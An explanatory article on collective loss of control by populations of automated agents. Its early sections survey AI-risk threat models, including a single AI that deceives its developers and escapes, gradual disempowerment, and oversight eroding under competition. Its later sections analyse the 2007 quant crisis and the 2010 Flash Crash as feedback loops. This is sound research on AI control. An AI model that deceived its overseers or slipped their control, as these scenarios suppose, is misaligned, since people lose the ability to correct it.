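# Loss of control without a controller in ecosystems of automated research agents

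## What it means to lose control when nobody is in control

Loss of control without a controller happens when a population of automated programs takes a harmful course that none of its members chose and none can stop alone. The best-documented cases come from financial markets, where trading programs have dealt with one another for decades. The US share crash of 6 May 2010, for example, happened while the programs were working as designed. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) reached the same idea by asking what many AI systems with many owners might do together. That question is no longer remote, because AI systems now carry out a growing share of AI research, in many places at once, and nobody directs the whole.

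### Agents, coupling and control

Here, an agent is a program that takes actions toward a goal without a person approving each one. It can be as simple as a trading program that follows one fixed rule, or it can be an AI research agent that designs an experiment, writes the code, runs it and evaluates the result. Whether agents "really" have goals does not change how they affect each other.

An ecosystem is a population of agents, with different owners or tasks, that affect one another through something they share, such as a market, a code library or a message board. Coupling is the channel through which one agent's action changes what another does. On a stock exchange, the price couples the traders. When one program sells, the price drops, and every program that tracks the price can respond. The number of possible couplings grows much faster than the number of agents, from 45 pairs among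 ten agents to 499,500 among a thousand.

Systems can be more or less tightly coupled. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied industrial accidents, called a system tightly coupled when it leaves little slack between one event and the next. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) applies Perrow's theory to AI. According to the theory, small faults in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled can combine into a disaster even though each part appears to work as intended.

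Agents can also act in the same way without any coupling between them. *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which several electricity companies each switch on their customers' car chargers and appliances when demand is lowest. Each company reasonably calculates that 2 a.m. is the best time, so a vast number of devices start at once and the grid becomes unstable. This is correlated behaviour, in which many agents do the same thing without having communicated, because they share a model, data or incentives. AI agents built on one underlying model are prone to it. The Gradient Institute, a research organisation, explains that operators find it hard to spot because every agent reaches the same conclusion with high confidence, which looks just like healthy agreement.

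A controller is a person, organisation or program that sets the direction of the whole population and can stop it. A stock exchange is not a controller in this sense, because it can halt trading but does not decide where prices go. Nor is a company that can direct its own agents but not its competitors'. Many ecosystems have people or organisations with some control over them, but no controller.

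### Feedback and gain

A feedback loop is a chain of effects that returns to its start and strengthens or weakens whatever began it. A thermostat creates a weakening loop, because when the room warms, the boiler shuts off and the room cools again. Chiodo and Müller describe a loop that did not settle down, at a dinner party one of them attended. The host kept bringing a guest more food, and the guest kept eating it. Both were trying to be polite, but in the host's culture it is rude to leave a guest's plate empty, and in the guest's it is rude to leave food on the plate. The meal ended only when the onlooker explained each person's custom to the other.

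Gain measures how strongly such a loop feeds itself. It is the number of further actions that one action sets off, on average. Call it *g*. One first action sets off *g* more, those set off *g*² more, and so on, so the total is

1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + …

If *g* is below 1, the terms shrink and the sum approaches a finite value *S*. Multiplying every term by *g* gives the same series without its first term, 1, so *gS* = *S* − 1 and *S* = 1/(1 − *g*).

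At a gain of 0.5, one original action leads to a total of 2 actions, counting itself. At 0.9 the total is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the total only from 2 to 2.5, while going from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it from 10 to 20. The gain in an ecosystem can therefore rise for a long time with little effect, until a small further rise makes a large difference. At a gain of 0.9, nine in every ten actions are responses to other actions, and only one responds to anything outside the loop.

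At a gain of 1, the formula breaks down because each round is as large as the last, so the total grows without limit. This was the case in the dinner party example, where each plate led to one more. Above 1, each round is larger than the one before. At a gain of 1.1, the fiftieth round is more than a hundred times the size of the first.

The arithmetic simplifies a good deal. It treats *g* as constant, but real agents run out of money, computing power or customers, so a gain that starts above 1 will eventually fall below it. The formula doesn't show how much damage happens before then. It also leaves out how long each round takes. Fifty rounds of a month each take about four years, which gives people time to intervene, while fifty rounds of a millisecond each take a twentieth of a second.

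### A rogue system, a seizure of power, and a drift

Most writing about losing control of AI describes a single system that deceives its developers for a while, then escapes them and acts abruptly to take control. In such a catastrophe, the developers would know which system was responsible, even if they could no longer switch it off.

A seizure of power differs from loss of control because the AI follows its operators' instructions. Those operators, who may be a government, a company or a handful of people, use it to dominate everyone else. The wrong people have control, so the task is to take it away from them or to keep them from getting it.

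A population of agents can drift without any system disobeying its owner or any group having a plan. Each owner may be content with what its own agent did that day. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a process of this kind that runs "without any coordinated power-seeking", and Chin notes that when harm comes from interactions between many parties, nobody can trace it to a single agent. An investigator looking for a rogue machine or conspirators may find neither. Making each agent more obedient may not help much if the agents were already doing what their owners asked. The three dangers can also overlap, since a rogue system could easily go unnoticed in a drifting population.

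### Where the idea comes from

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that AI could improve recursively without any single system improving itself. In the 2010s, people who worried about very capable AI had usually pictured one agent that rewrites its own code and grows more intelligent each time. Drexler instead saw AI research as many separate tasks, such as designing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network architectures and designing chips, none of which requires a generally intelligent system. Humans do these tasks now, so if AI can gradually automate human tasks, it can gradually automate AI research. Each improvement speeds up the next, and progress may become extremely fast. Drexler described this kind of recursive improvement as "systemic, not internal to distinct systems or agents". The later "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, that general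 intelligence may first appear across a network of narrower agents, is a related idea.

Drexler found this reassuring. He expected such progress to be "readily controlled". He conceded that people will hand over tactical control in markets and on battlefields, where quick reactions are an advantage, but he saw little reason for them to hand over strategic decisions. Strategy, he argued, is slower and has higher stakes, and people can evaluate a machine's advice.

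Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, called the ideas important but remained sceptical of many of the conclusions. One difficulty is that a person who simply wants to be rich has every reason to prefer an agent that earns money in any way it can, with hardly any supervision, to a menu of well-defined services. Kulveit and colleagues contradict Drexler more directly, as they expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to lose out to firms that do not. The line between tactics and strategy is a further problem in a population of agents, because many tactical decisions, each delegated for good reasons, can add up to a strategic decision that nobody made. Drexler's account of the mechanism still looks sound, but these problems make his reassurance much less convincing.

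Andrew Critch (2021) illustrated the worry with a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Software companies sell an AI tool that can do a manager's job. Firms that adopt it move faster, and firms that do not fall behind. The most automated firms begin to trade mainly with each other, forming what Critch calls a production web. Regulators lose track of how these firms produce so much so cheaply, while everybody enjoys the cheap goods. By the time people agree that the web is not serving their long-term interests, they depend on it too heavily to shut it down, and it uses up the land, water and air people need.

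Critch then retells the story with some details changed. Engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or the banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed by the firms, but the ending stays the same. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to run its course whichever agents carry out the steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler soon catches up. It may even be easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than to talk one person out of it. Critch thinks competitive pressure is what keeps the group together, and he wants researchers to look for ways to reduce that pressure as well as to improve each agent. In his fastest version, the gain is enormous because automated factories each build five more like themselves every day until their materials run out. Starting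 from one factory, even if each lasted only one day, 78,125 new ones would be built on the seventh day.

The story's weakness is how the individual firms behave. If each firm's AI chief executive did what the shareholders wanted, it would warn the board well before the air ran out, because shareholders need air, and it would have good reason to seek a deal with its counterparts at other firms. An AI that did neither would be misaligned in the familiar way, and the story would only be describing many such systems. The reply is that boards would reduce supervision themselves. Each would tell its AI to move faster and check in less often because the other boards were doing so, even though all of them wished that everyone would stop. This plausibly explains how supervision erodes, but it explains extinction less well, because the case for a deal grows as the harm becomes obvious to both the boards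 and their AIs.

Kulveit and colleagues look beyond firms to whole societies. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well largely because these systems cannot function without them. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US output, and for more than a century about 60% of output has gone to pay for labour. A government that relies on its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive and reasonably cooperative. If AI replaces workers, soldiers and officials, that dependence disappears, much as it has weakened in states that live on oil revenue. Losing human influence in one of these systems also speeds its loss in the others. Firms that profit from automation can spend the proceeds on shaping policy and public opinion, and friendlier policy brings more automation.

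Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that every feedback loop in this account is reinforcing. People get frightened, organise, strike and vote, and their resistance is also feedback, which slows things down. A society that slides toward catastrophe without serious opposition does not look much like any society in history. The criticism is fair but not quite complete, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether one system could hold another in check. They argue that the attempt can simply move the problem. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their wages, it gains leverage over them just as it stops needing their taxes. This shows that one check can fail, but not that all the checks together are too weak. The two sides disagree about whether resistance would keep the gain below 1, and neither has measured it.

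Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, set out to replace stories with a taxonomy. They distinguish agents that fail to cooperate although they share a goal, agents whose different goals bring them into conflict, and agents that cooperate where people wanted them to compete. Behind these failures they list seven risk factors:

- information asymmetries, where some agents know what others do not;
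- network effects, where a small change in the agents or their connections alters the whole group;
- selection pressures, which favour some kinds of behaviour over others;
- destabilising dynamics, including feedback loops;
- difficulties of commitment and trust;
- emergent agency, where a group shows goals or abilities that no member has;
- multi-agent security, meaning attacks and weaknesses that exist only because there are many agents.

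An experiment by Hammond and colleagues shows how little misbehaviour a bad result requires. They had GPT-3.5, a language model, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and after each rewrite they tested how well the model could answer factual questions from the text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, though nobody had asked for a falsehood at any stage. Hammond and colleagues conclude that aligning each agent with its owner is not enough, because capable agents with very similar aims can still cause a disaster together.

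Their evidence for some of the seven risk factors is thin. They call their discussion of emergent agency "quite speculative", and it is the only factor for which they offer no case study. They also acknowledge that most research on destabilising dynamics had used simple AI systems in small, abstract games. The factors overlap, so almost any failure will fit at least one of them, and the list therefore can't be used to estimate how likely a given failure is. That requires looking at what happened in particular cases.

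### Four questions for any case

1. What did each agent respond to?
2. What coupled the agents?
3. What amplified the effect?
4. What ended it, or could have?

Chiodo and Müller recount a 2011 episode that shows how the questions apply. Two booksellers on Amazon used programs to price a biology book, *The Making of a Fly*. Each program responded only to the other's price, which it read from Amazon's public listing. One set its price slightly below its rival's. The other set its price at about 1.27 times its rival's, perhaps because that seller did not own a copy and planned to buy the cheaper one if an order came in. The programs ran once a day, so the price rose by about 27% a day and reached $23,698,655.93.

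Then one of the sellers noticed, corrected the price and switched the program off. The other program kept running and was soon offering a copy at 1.27 times the lowest price again, but this was harmless because no other program was raising its price in response. The episode had no controller and a gain well above 1, but it was not a full loss of control, because the loop needed both programs and either seller could end it alone. In a population of thousands, an owner who pulls out may leave the loop running and lose business to everyone who stayed in.

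## August 2007: funds that lost money because they held the same positions

In the second week of August 2007, a group of US hedge funds fell into a loop of selling. Each fund that sold shares to limit its losses caused losses at other funds holding the same shares, and those funds then sold too. The Amazon price spiral had ended when one bookseller pulled out, but here pulling out kept the loop going. By the following week, newspapers were reporting losses of 5% to 30% for the month at some of the most consistently profitable funds in the industry.

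### Market-neutral funds and leverage

These were quantitative funds, or "quants", which use computer models to choose their trades. Most were also market-neutral. A market-neutral fund buys shares its model predicts will do well and sells short an equal value of shares it predicts will do badly. Selling short means borrowing a share, selling it and buying it back later, which makes money if the price drops. When the whole market falls 3%, the fund loses on the shares it owns and gains about as much on the ones it has shorted. Its profit comes from the difference in returns between the two groups, spread over several hundred companies.

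That difference is usually small, so the funds borrow to enlarge it. Leverage is the total value of a fund's positions, bought and shorted, divided by its own capital. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) gives the example of a fund with $25 million of capital that buys $100 million of shares and shorts another $100 million. Its leverage is 8:1, so a profit or loss of $2 million is 8% of its capital. Lenders cap leverage, and a fund that exceeds its cap has to find more capital or sell shares, regardless of whether they are worth owning. This is called forced selling.

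Khandani and Lo couldn't see inside the funds, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same general type. Every day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts the ones that did better. If there are *N* shares, the amount it puts into share *i* is

*w*ᵢ = −(1/*N*)(*R*ᵢ − *R*ₘ)

where *R*ᵢ is the share's return on the previous day and *R*ₘ is the average return. The strategy is called contrarian because it bets that yesterday's moves will partly reverse. They often do, since a share may have dropped merely because somebody was in a hurry to sell, and whoever buys it earns a reward for stepping in.

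The strategy's average daily return before trading costs fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007. Khandani and Lo attribute the decline partly to competition, as more money went into trading the same reversals. Funds that wanted to keep their returns up had to borrow more. By 2007 the strategy needed leverage of almost 9:1 to earn what it had earned at 2:1 in 1998. Crowding therefore made the funds more fragile, as well as more alike, before any of them started selling.

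### The week of 6 August

The daily figures from Khandani and Lo show how odd the week was. The last column assumes leverage of 8:1, which they considered realistic.

| Day | S&P 500 share index | Strategy at 2:1 | Strategy at 8:1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday 6 August | +2.42% | +0.50% | +2.00% |
| Tuesday 7 August | +0.62% | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 August | +1.44% | −2.83% | −11.33% |
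| Thursday 9 August | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 August | +0.04% | +5.92% | +23.67% |

Monday probably did harm too, although the table doesn't show it. Khandani and Lo (2008), in a second paper also called *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, ran the contrarian strategy on individual trades at five-minute intervals. They found signs of a brief burst of selling on Wednesday 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on Monday 6 August, from the market's opening until about 1 p.m. Both began with financial companies and with shares that funds using common ranking methods would have bought or shorted.

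The strategy lost money on Tuesday and far more on Wednesday, although the market rose on both days. By the end of Wednesday, the well-known fund Highbridge Statistical Opportunities was down 18% for the month. On Thursday the losses continued, and the wider market fell too. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Under the usual bell curve, a move of that size would not be expected even once in the lifetime of the universe, so the sensible conclusion is that the risk models were wrong. They estimated risk from past prices, which contained no record of what would happen if everyone with the same portfolio sold at once.

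On Friday most of the losses reversed. A fund with 8:1 leverage that kept its positions the same size all week would have finished down only 1.72%. If it had halved them before Thursday's opening, as a prudent manager might, it would have finished down about 8%, because it would have missed half of Friday's rebound. Many funds cut their positions, and a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in the week.

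### What Khandani and Lo inferred

Khandani and Lo think the owner of at least one large market-neutral portfolio was unwinding it, selling what it held and buying back what it had shorted. This pushed prices against every fund with similar positions. By Wednesday night those funds had lost so much that they or their lenders decided to reduce their positions, and their selling caused Thursday's losses. Khandani and Lo suspect that the first seller was a bank's trading desk or a fund with several lines of business. It may have lost money on risky US home loans and sold its shares because they were the easiest to turn into cash.

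All of this is inferred, because funds kept their positions secret and Khandani and Lo had no access to trading records from any fund or broker. They point out that several managers might have chosen to reduce their borrowing in early August without realising how many others held the same shares. They couldn't tell from their data whether a sale was forced or made out of caution.

The case that somebody unwound a market-neutral portfolio is stronger. The market rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, whereas it should have fallen if ordinary funds had been dumping shares. Many of the companies hit hardest were mid-sized, which suit market-neutral funds because tiny companies are hard to trade in bulk and the largest offer little profit. The rebound also suggests that the sellers had needed cash, since bad news about the companies would have kept prices down. In early August, a share's position in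 five standard rankings explained more than 10% of the variation in how heavily it traded, well above the level earlier in the year.

In 2007 Khandani and Lo wrote that some people in the industry already knew what had happened, but a year later they thought that even the people directly involved may not have understood the wider situation.

### How the selling feeds itself

To illustrate the loop, suppose four funds each hold $100 million of the same company's shares, bought with $20 million of their own money and $80 million of loans. None of them shorts stock, so each fund's leverage is its holdings divided by its capital. That ratio is 5, the most their lenders allow. Every $20 million of sales lowers the share price by 1%.

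A fifth, smaller fund needs cash and sells its $20 million of the same shares. The price drops 1%. Each of the four funds now has shares worth $99 million and still owes $80 million, so its capital is $19 million and its leverage is 5.2. To get back to 5, it can hold only $95 million, so it sells $4 million. Together the four sell $16 million, which lowers the price another 0.8% and puts them over the limit again.

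Twenty million dollars of selling has set off sixteen million more, which is a gain of 0.8. If the gain stayed at 0.8, the price would fall by 5% in total. In this example it falls by a little under 4%, because the funds have fewer shares to sell in each round, which reduces the gain. Each fund loses about 18% of its capital, compared with the 5% it would have lost from the first 1% drop alone.

More generally, let a fund hold *H* of the shares at leverage *L*. When the price falls by a fraction *x*, the fund loses *xH* of capital and can support *LxH* less in holdings. The fall itself has already removed *xH*, so the fund must sell the remaining (*L* − 1)*xH*. With *n* such funds, and a price that falls by a fraction *k* for each dollar sold, the gain is

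*g* = *n*(*L* − 1)*Hk*

The table gives the gain at the start of the selling when each fund holds $100 million.

| Leverage | 2 funds | 4 funds | 6 funds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

At a leverage of 5, going from four funds to six is enough to raise the gain above 1. A fund can't work out its place in this table from its own books, because they show its own leverage but not how many other funds hold the same shares or how much those funds have borrowed.

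Overlap affects both how much a fund loses when the shared company's price drops and how much of that company's stock it then sells. Suppose each fund puts only half its money into the shared company and the rest into assets whose prices its own sales don't affect. When the shared company's price drops 1%, the fund loses half as much capital as before, and only half of the sales it has to make are of that company's shares. The gain therefore falls to a quarter of what it was, from 0.8 to 0.2.

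The remaining term, *k*, depends on who is willing to buy. If fewer traders are willing, so that $10 million of sales moves the price 1%, the gain doubles. Khandani and Lo think something like this happened on 8 August. Some hedge funds had been making money as informal market makers, buying whatever others were rushing to sell. Unlike official market makers, they had no duty to keep trading, and after two days of losses they seem to have stopped. A real market-neutral fund also loses on its short positions as well as its long ones, because a similar fund that unwinds buys back the shares they have both shorted and drives up the price.

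### Coupled by similarity

The funds didn't need to communicate for this to happen. They affected one another through prices, but only funds with similar positions suffered serious harm. On the Tuesday and Wednesday, no other kind of hedge fund reported major losses.

Khandani and Lo illustrate this with a deliberately silly strategy in which several big funds buy every company whose identification number is odd and short every company whose number is even. If one fund has to unwind quickly, all of them lose money, whether or not the strategy makes sense or the funds have heard of each other.

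The real funds were alike because they searched the same price histories and found the same patterns, such as the tendency of cheap shares to outperform expensive ones, and because many used the same few commercial programs to measure risk. The people who ran them did sometimes talk to each other. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Blow-Up* (2007), 200 quants gathered at the bank Merrill Lynch shortly after the market closed on Wednesday the 8th. But two of the three bad days were already over by then, and Thursday was just as bad as Wednesday.

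Talking earlier might not have helped much either. If all the funds had agreed to borrow less, each could have gained by secretly borrowing more while the others kept to the agreement, and Khandani and Lo saw no way to enforce such a deal. During the crisis, selling was the prudent choice for a fund near its limit, but it made things worse for the other funds. The episode was short, but it fits the definition of loss of control without a controller quite well. It seems to have ended because the forced sellers had finished and buyers with new money had noticed the low prices.

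### Does AI make funds more alike?

*Penalize the Common Trade* (2026) describes how two funds that build different kinds of model may still end up in the same trade, because they train the models on similar prices and company filings and towards similar goals. Gong (2026) argues in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* that the risk to the system depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how varied they are and how tightly their actions are coupled. August 2007 supports this, because the contrarian strategy is simple enough to write on one line.

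*AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (Meng and Chen, 2026) gives a formula for how long a profitable trading signal lasts. The signal's half-life is ln 2/(θ + δ), where θ is the rate at which it would fade anyway and δ is the extra fading caused by AI funds trading on it together. With θ at 0.012 a month, the half-life without AI is about 58 months. It drops to about 18 months under the assumption that 70% of institutions use AI and their signals have a correlation of 0.6. In the paper's simulation, institutional portfolios also became 42% more alike between 2013 and 2024, but a model that assumes correlated signals will naturally produce correlated portfolios.

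Some evidence from real markets supports this. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) cites work by Didisheim and colleagues on a strategy that trades on news. The strategy's ratio of return to risk fell from a peak near 4.5 to between 2.1 and 2.5 in the years after 2018, which they attribute to other investors using language models to read the same news. They may well be right, but a shrinking profit is weak evidence of danger. The contrarian strategy's daily return fell by nine-tenths between 1995 and 2007, and language models played no part in that. Crowding becomes dangerous when the investors holding the same positions have also borrowed heavily, and returns alone don't show whether they have.

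Hansen and Lee (2025), as summarised in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), gave language models a classic test of herding, in which each trader has private information and can also see what earlier traders did. The models followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, against 46% to 51% for finance professionals. They joined a chain of copying in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. This is encouraging, but copying wasn't the problem in 2007. Agents that decide independently will still crowd into the same trade if they all reach the same conclusion.

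Whether AI trading agents behave alike seems to depend on the mix of models. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that language models trading in simulated markets finished with more similar portfolio values than people did. Copies of one model are especially likely to make the same choices. But *Machine Spirits* (2026) found a wide range of trading behaviour across different models, so agents in a market that used many models might act less alike than the quant funds of 2007.

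The best counter-evidence comes from Meng and Chen's own paper, *AI Disclosures and Fund Return Comovement* (2026). They checked the brochures of 1,067 US investment advisers to see which ones said they used AI in their investment decisions, then compared 601 funds whose advisers did with 1,422 whose advisers didn't mention it. Returns in the AI group moved together slightly less than in the other group, though the difference could be chance. Around the market scares of March 2020, August 2024 and April 2025, what the AI funds sold overlapped more each time, by 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points, but each of those differences could be chance too.

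This should lower anyone's confidence that AI has already made funds dangerously alike, but it doesn't rule out another August 2007. Advisers who say nothing about AI may still use it, and when Meng and Chen had a second language model sort the same brochures, its results often differed from the first model's. Most of the funds in the study are also a poor guide to that risk, because they are mutual funds and exchange-traded funds, which US law lets borrow far less than hedge funds do. A direct test would require data on which model each fund runs, when the fund started using it and how often staff overrule it, and public filings include none of this.

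## 6 May 2010: a market crash made by programs working as designed

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour, in what people now call the Flash Crash. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes. The funds of August 2007 had hurt one another because they all held the same positions. In the Flash Crash, the programs were designed for quite different purposes, and most of them seem to have worked as intended.

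### Order books and the E-mini

Much of the story concerns the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. For every point the index falls, the seller of a contract gains $50 and the buyer loses the same amount. On 6 May a contract covered about $55,000 worth of shares. An investor who owns shares and fears a fall can hedge by selling E-minis instead of the shares, so that gains on one offset losses on the other.

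The E-mini trades on a single electronic exchange, run by CME Group in Chicago. Traders send orders with a quantity and a price, and the exchange keeps those that nobody has yet accepted in a list called the order book. Suppose the best offers to buy are 300 contracts at 1,100.00 points and 500 at 1,099.75. A trader who wants to sell 600 contracts at once gets the first price for 300 and the second for the other 300, which leaves the best remaining offer a quarter of a point lower. That quarter-point is a tick, the smallest amount by which the price can change. The quantity waiting in the book is its depth. A sale of a given size can move the price much further when the book is thin, meaning that it has little depth.

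Buyers and sellers rarely turn up at the same moment, so market makers buy from sellers and sell to buyers shortly afterwards, ideally for slightly more. They try to hold few contracts, since they lose money if the price drops while they hold them. High-frequency traders do much the same with programs that act within thousandths of a second. Nobody on the E-mini market has to do this, so traders do it when they expect to profit.

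Arbitrageurs connect the E-mini to the share markets. SPY, a fund whose shares trade on stock exchanges, tracks the same index as the E-mini, so the two prices should move together. If the E-mini gets cheaper than SPY, an arbitrageur buys the E-mini and sells SPY until the gap closes. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, points out that this trading carries the effect of an order in one market into another.

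### The afternoon, minute by minute

Staff at the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, published a joint account that September, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. Bad news from Europe had made traders nervous, prices had been swinging all day, and the order books were thinning.

At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owned. No trader had changed its position by that much in a day since the start of the year. The program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the whole market in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale was going.

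High-frequency traders and other intermediaries bought many of the first contracts, as did investors who wanted to keep them and arbitrageurs who sold shares at the same time. But the high-frequency traders didn't want to hold their contracts and soon began selling alongside the original program. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the E-mini fell about 3%, and the arbitrageurs' selling pushed SPY down by about the same amount.

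Then the high-frequency traders began buying and reselling the same contracts among themselves. In the fourteen seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the market's volume, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The joint report, as quoted in the trade news service FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, called this a "hot potato" effect. Trading volume was high, but hardly anyone was buying contracts to keep. By 2:45:28 the order book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of its depth that morning.

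At that moment CME Group's Stop Logic, an automatic safeguard, stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Many traders leave stop orders, which turn into orders to sell once the price drops to a chosen level. When few orders are on the book, one stop order can push the price low enough to set off the next. Stop Logic is triggered when such a chain is about to move the E-mini by more than 6 points. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no order could execute. An auction then set the price at which trading restarted.

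The price stopped falling almost at once. CME Group testified the following week that the E-mini reopened with buyers offering 1,056.50 and climbed to 1,097 within three minutes. The pause gave buyers time to send in orders before anyone could sell further, and the timing of the recovery is good evidence that this helped. It isn't proof, because the price had fallen so far that bargain hunters might have arrived anyway.

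Individual shares had no such pause, and many had yet to reach their lowest prices. Falling prices had set off customers' stop orders, and buyers had withdrawn. Some of the few buy orders left were stub quotes, placeholder offers at absurd prices that nobody expects to trade at. CME Group (2010) urged regulators to abolish them because they could let a valuable share sell for a penny. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. By 3:08 the E-mini had nearly recovered and most other prices were back to normal. The exchanges later cancelled the extreme trades, and CME Group asked for cancellation rules that everyone would know in advance.

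### What the trading records showed

The best evidence about how the programs behaved comes from Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*. They had confidential records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the account on each side, whereas Khandani and Lo had to infer from prices what funds did in 2007. Kirilenko and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how each one traded.

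| Category | How they identified it |
| --- | --- |
| High-frequency traders | The 16 most active intermediaries |
| Market makers | All other intermediaries |
| Fundamental buyers and sellers | Ended the day with a net purchase or sale of at least 15% of what they traded |
| Small traders | Traded fewer than 10 contracts that day |
| Opportunistic traders | Everyone else, including many arbitrageurs |

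To count as an intermediary, an account had to trade at least 10 contracts on one of the three days before the crash. On average, it also had to end the day with a position no larger than 5% of its trading volume and stay close to that position throughout the day. Kirilenko and colleagues selected the accounts using those three days and kept the same group for 6 May, so an intermediary that behaved strangely in the crash stayed in the sample.

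The high-frequency traders accounted for about 34% of volume on the three earlier days and 29% on 6 May, but they could absorb very little of the selling. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the market makers never held more than 1,500, while the program had 75,000 to sell. In the minutes before the crash, fundamental sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought. Opportunistic traders bought most of the difference, probably because they could sell shares at the same time.

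To see whether the intermediaries changed their behaviour, Kirilenko and colleagues compared what each group held with the price, second by second, using the equation

Δ*y*ₜ = α + φΔ*y*ₜ₋₁ + δ*y*ₜ₋₁ + Σ β*ᵢ*Δ*p*ₜ₋ᵢ + ε

Here *y*ₜ is the group's holding in second *t*, Δ*p* is the change in price, the sum covers the current second and the 20 before it, and ε is what the equation doesn't explain. A negative δ means the group tends to sell when it holds a lot. If β₀ is positive, the group buys in the seconds when the price rises and sells in the seconds when it falls.

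β₀ was positive for high-frequency traders and negative for market makers, as expected of traders who buy what others are eager to sell. When prices collapsed on 6 May, the market makers' pattern changed but the high-frequency traders' did not. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further. The market makers kept theirs until after the pause.

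The high-frequency traders did some harm, because the same behaviour had a very different effect once the market around it had changed. That morning the order book had held buy orders for roughly 100,000 contracts, so a sale of 2,000 was minor. Just before the pause, a sale of that size was larger than all the remaining buy orders. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* draws the same lesson for AI agents, that every component can work as designed while the total effect is destabilising.

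The records include only completed trades, so Kirilenko and colleagues couldn't see who had withdrawn their buy orders. The researchers also make no claim about whether the high-frequency traders' sales caused the price changes or responded to them. The regulators' report relied partly on an early version of their work, so the two are not independent.

### How trading volume fed the selling

The sell program used trading volume as a guide to how much the market could absorb. That is reasonable on most days, since a busy market usually has many buyers. On 6 May, much of the volume came from high-frequency traders trading contracts with each other, and the program sold faster in response.

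Suppose each contract it sells changes hands *k* times before somebody keeps it, counting the program's own sale. Each sale then adds *k* contracts to the minute's volume, and in the next minute the program sells 9% of that in addition to what it would have sold anyway. The gain is

*g* = 0.09*k*

The gain is 0.45 if contracts change hands 5 times, 0.9 if they change hands 10 times, and above 1 if they change hands 12 times. The gain can exceed 1 without either program malfunctioning, and neither owner could have found *k* by testing their own program alone.

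This loop could speed up the selling but not increase the total, because the program was always going to stop at 75,000 contracts. The speed mattered a lot because intermediaries who can hold only a few thousand contracts at a time can handle a much larger sale if they have time to find buyers who will keep them.

The loop's strength is harder to establish. Volume on 6 May was more than double its level on the previous three days, but much of that was a response to the news, and nobody has shown how much the program itself caused. The final plunge also came too quickly for the loop to explain it well. About 55,000 contracts traded in the fourteen seconds of hot-potato trading, which would have led the program to sell about 5,000 over the next minute. Most of those sales would have come after the pause, when the price was rising. Those last seconds fit better with a different loop, in which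 buyers withdrew as the price fell, so each further sale pushed the price down more than the last.

### The dispute over the cause

The joint report treated the sell program as the trigger. It didn't name the seller, but news reports identified it as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas fund manager. During the investigation, FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported that the regulators had highlighted one firm that executed only sell orders between 2:32 and 2:51 p.m.

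CME Group defended the seller the day after the report came out. It said the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day. The program made less than 5% of all sales in the three and a half minutes before the low point, when prices fell fastest, and it sold more than half its contracts while the price was rising. CME Group has an interest in defending the seller, since it runs the market and large investors are its customers, but its figures are consistent with the regulators'. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, which left about 40,000 to sell during the recovery.

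The program sold more than twice as fast while prices were recovering as while they were falling, at roughly 7,000 contracts a minute compared with 2,600. Heavy selling alone was therefore not enough to make prices collapse, and the availability of buyers also mattered.

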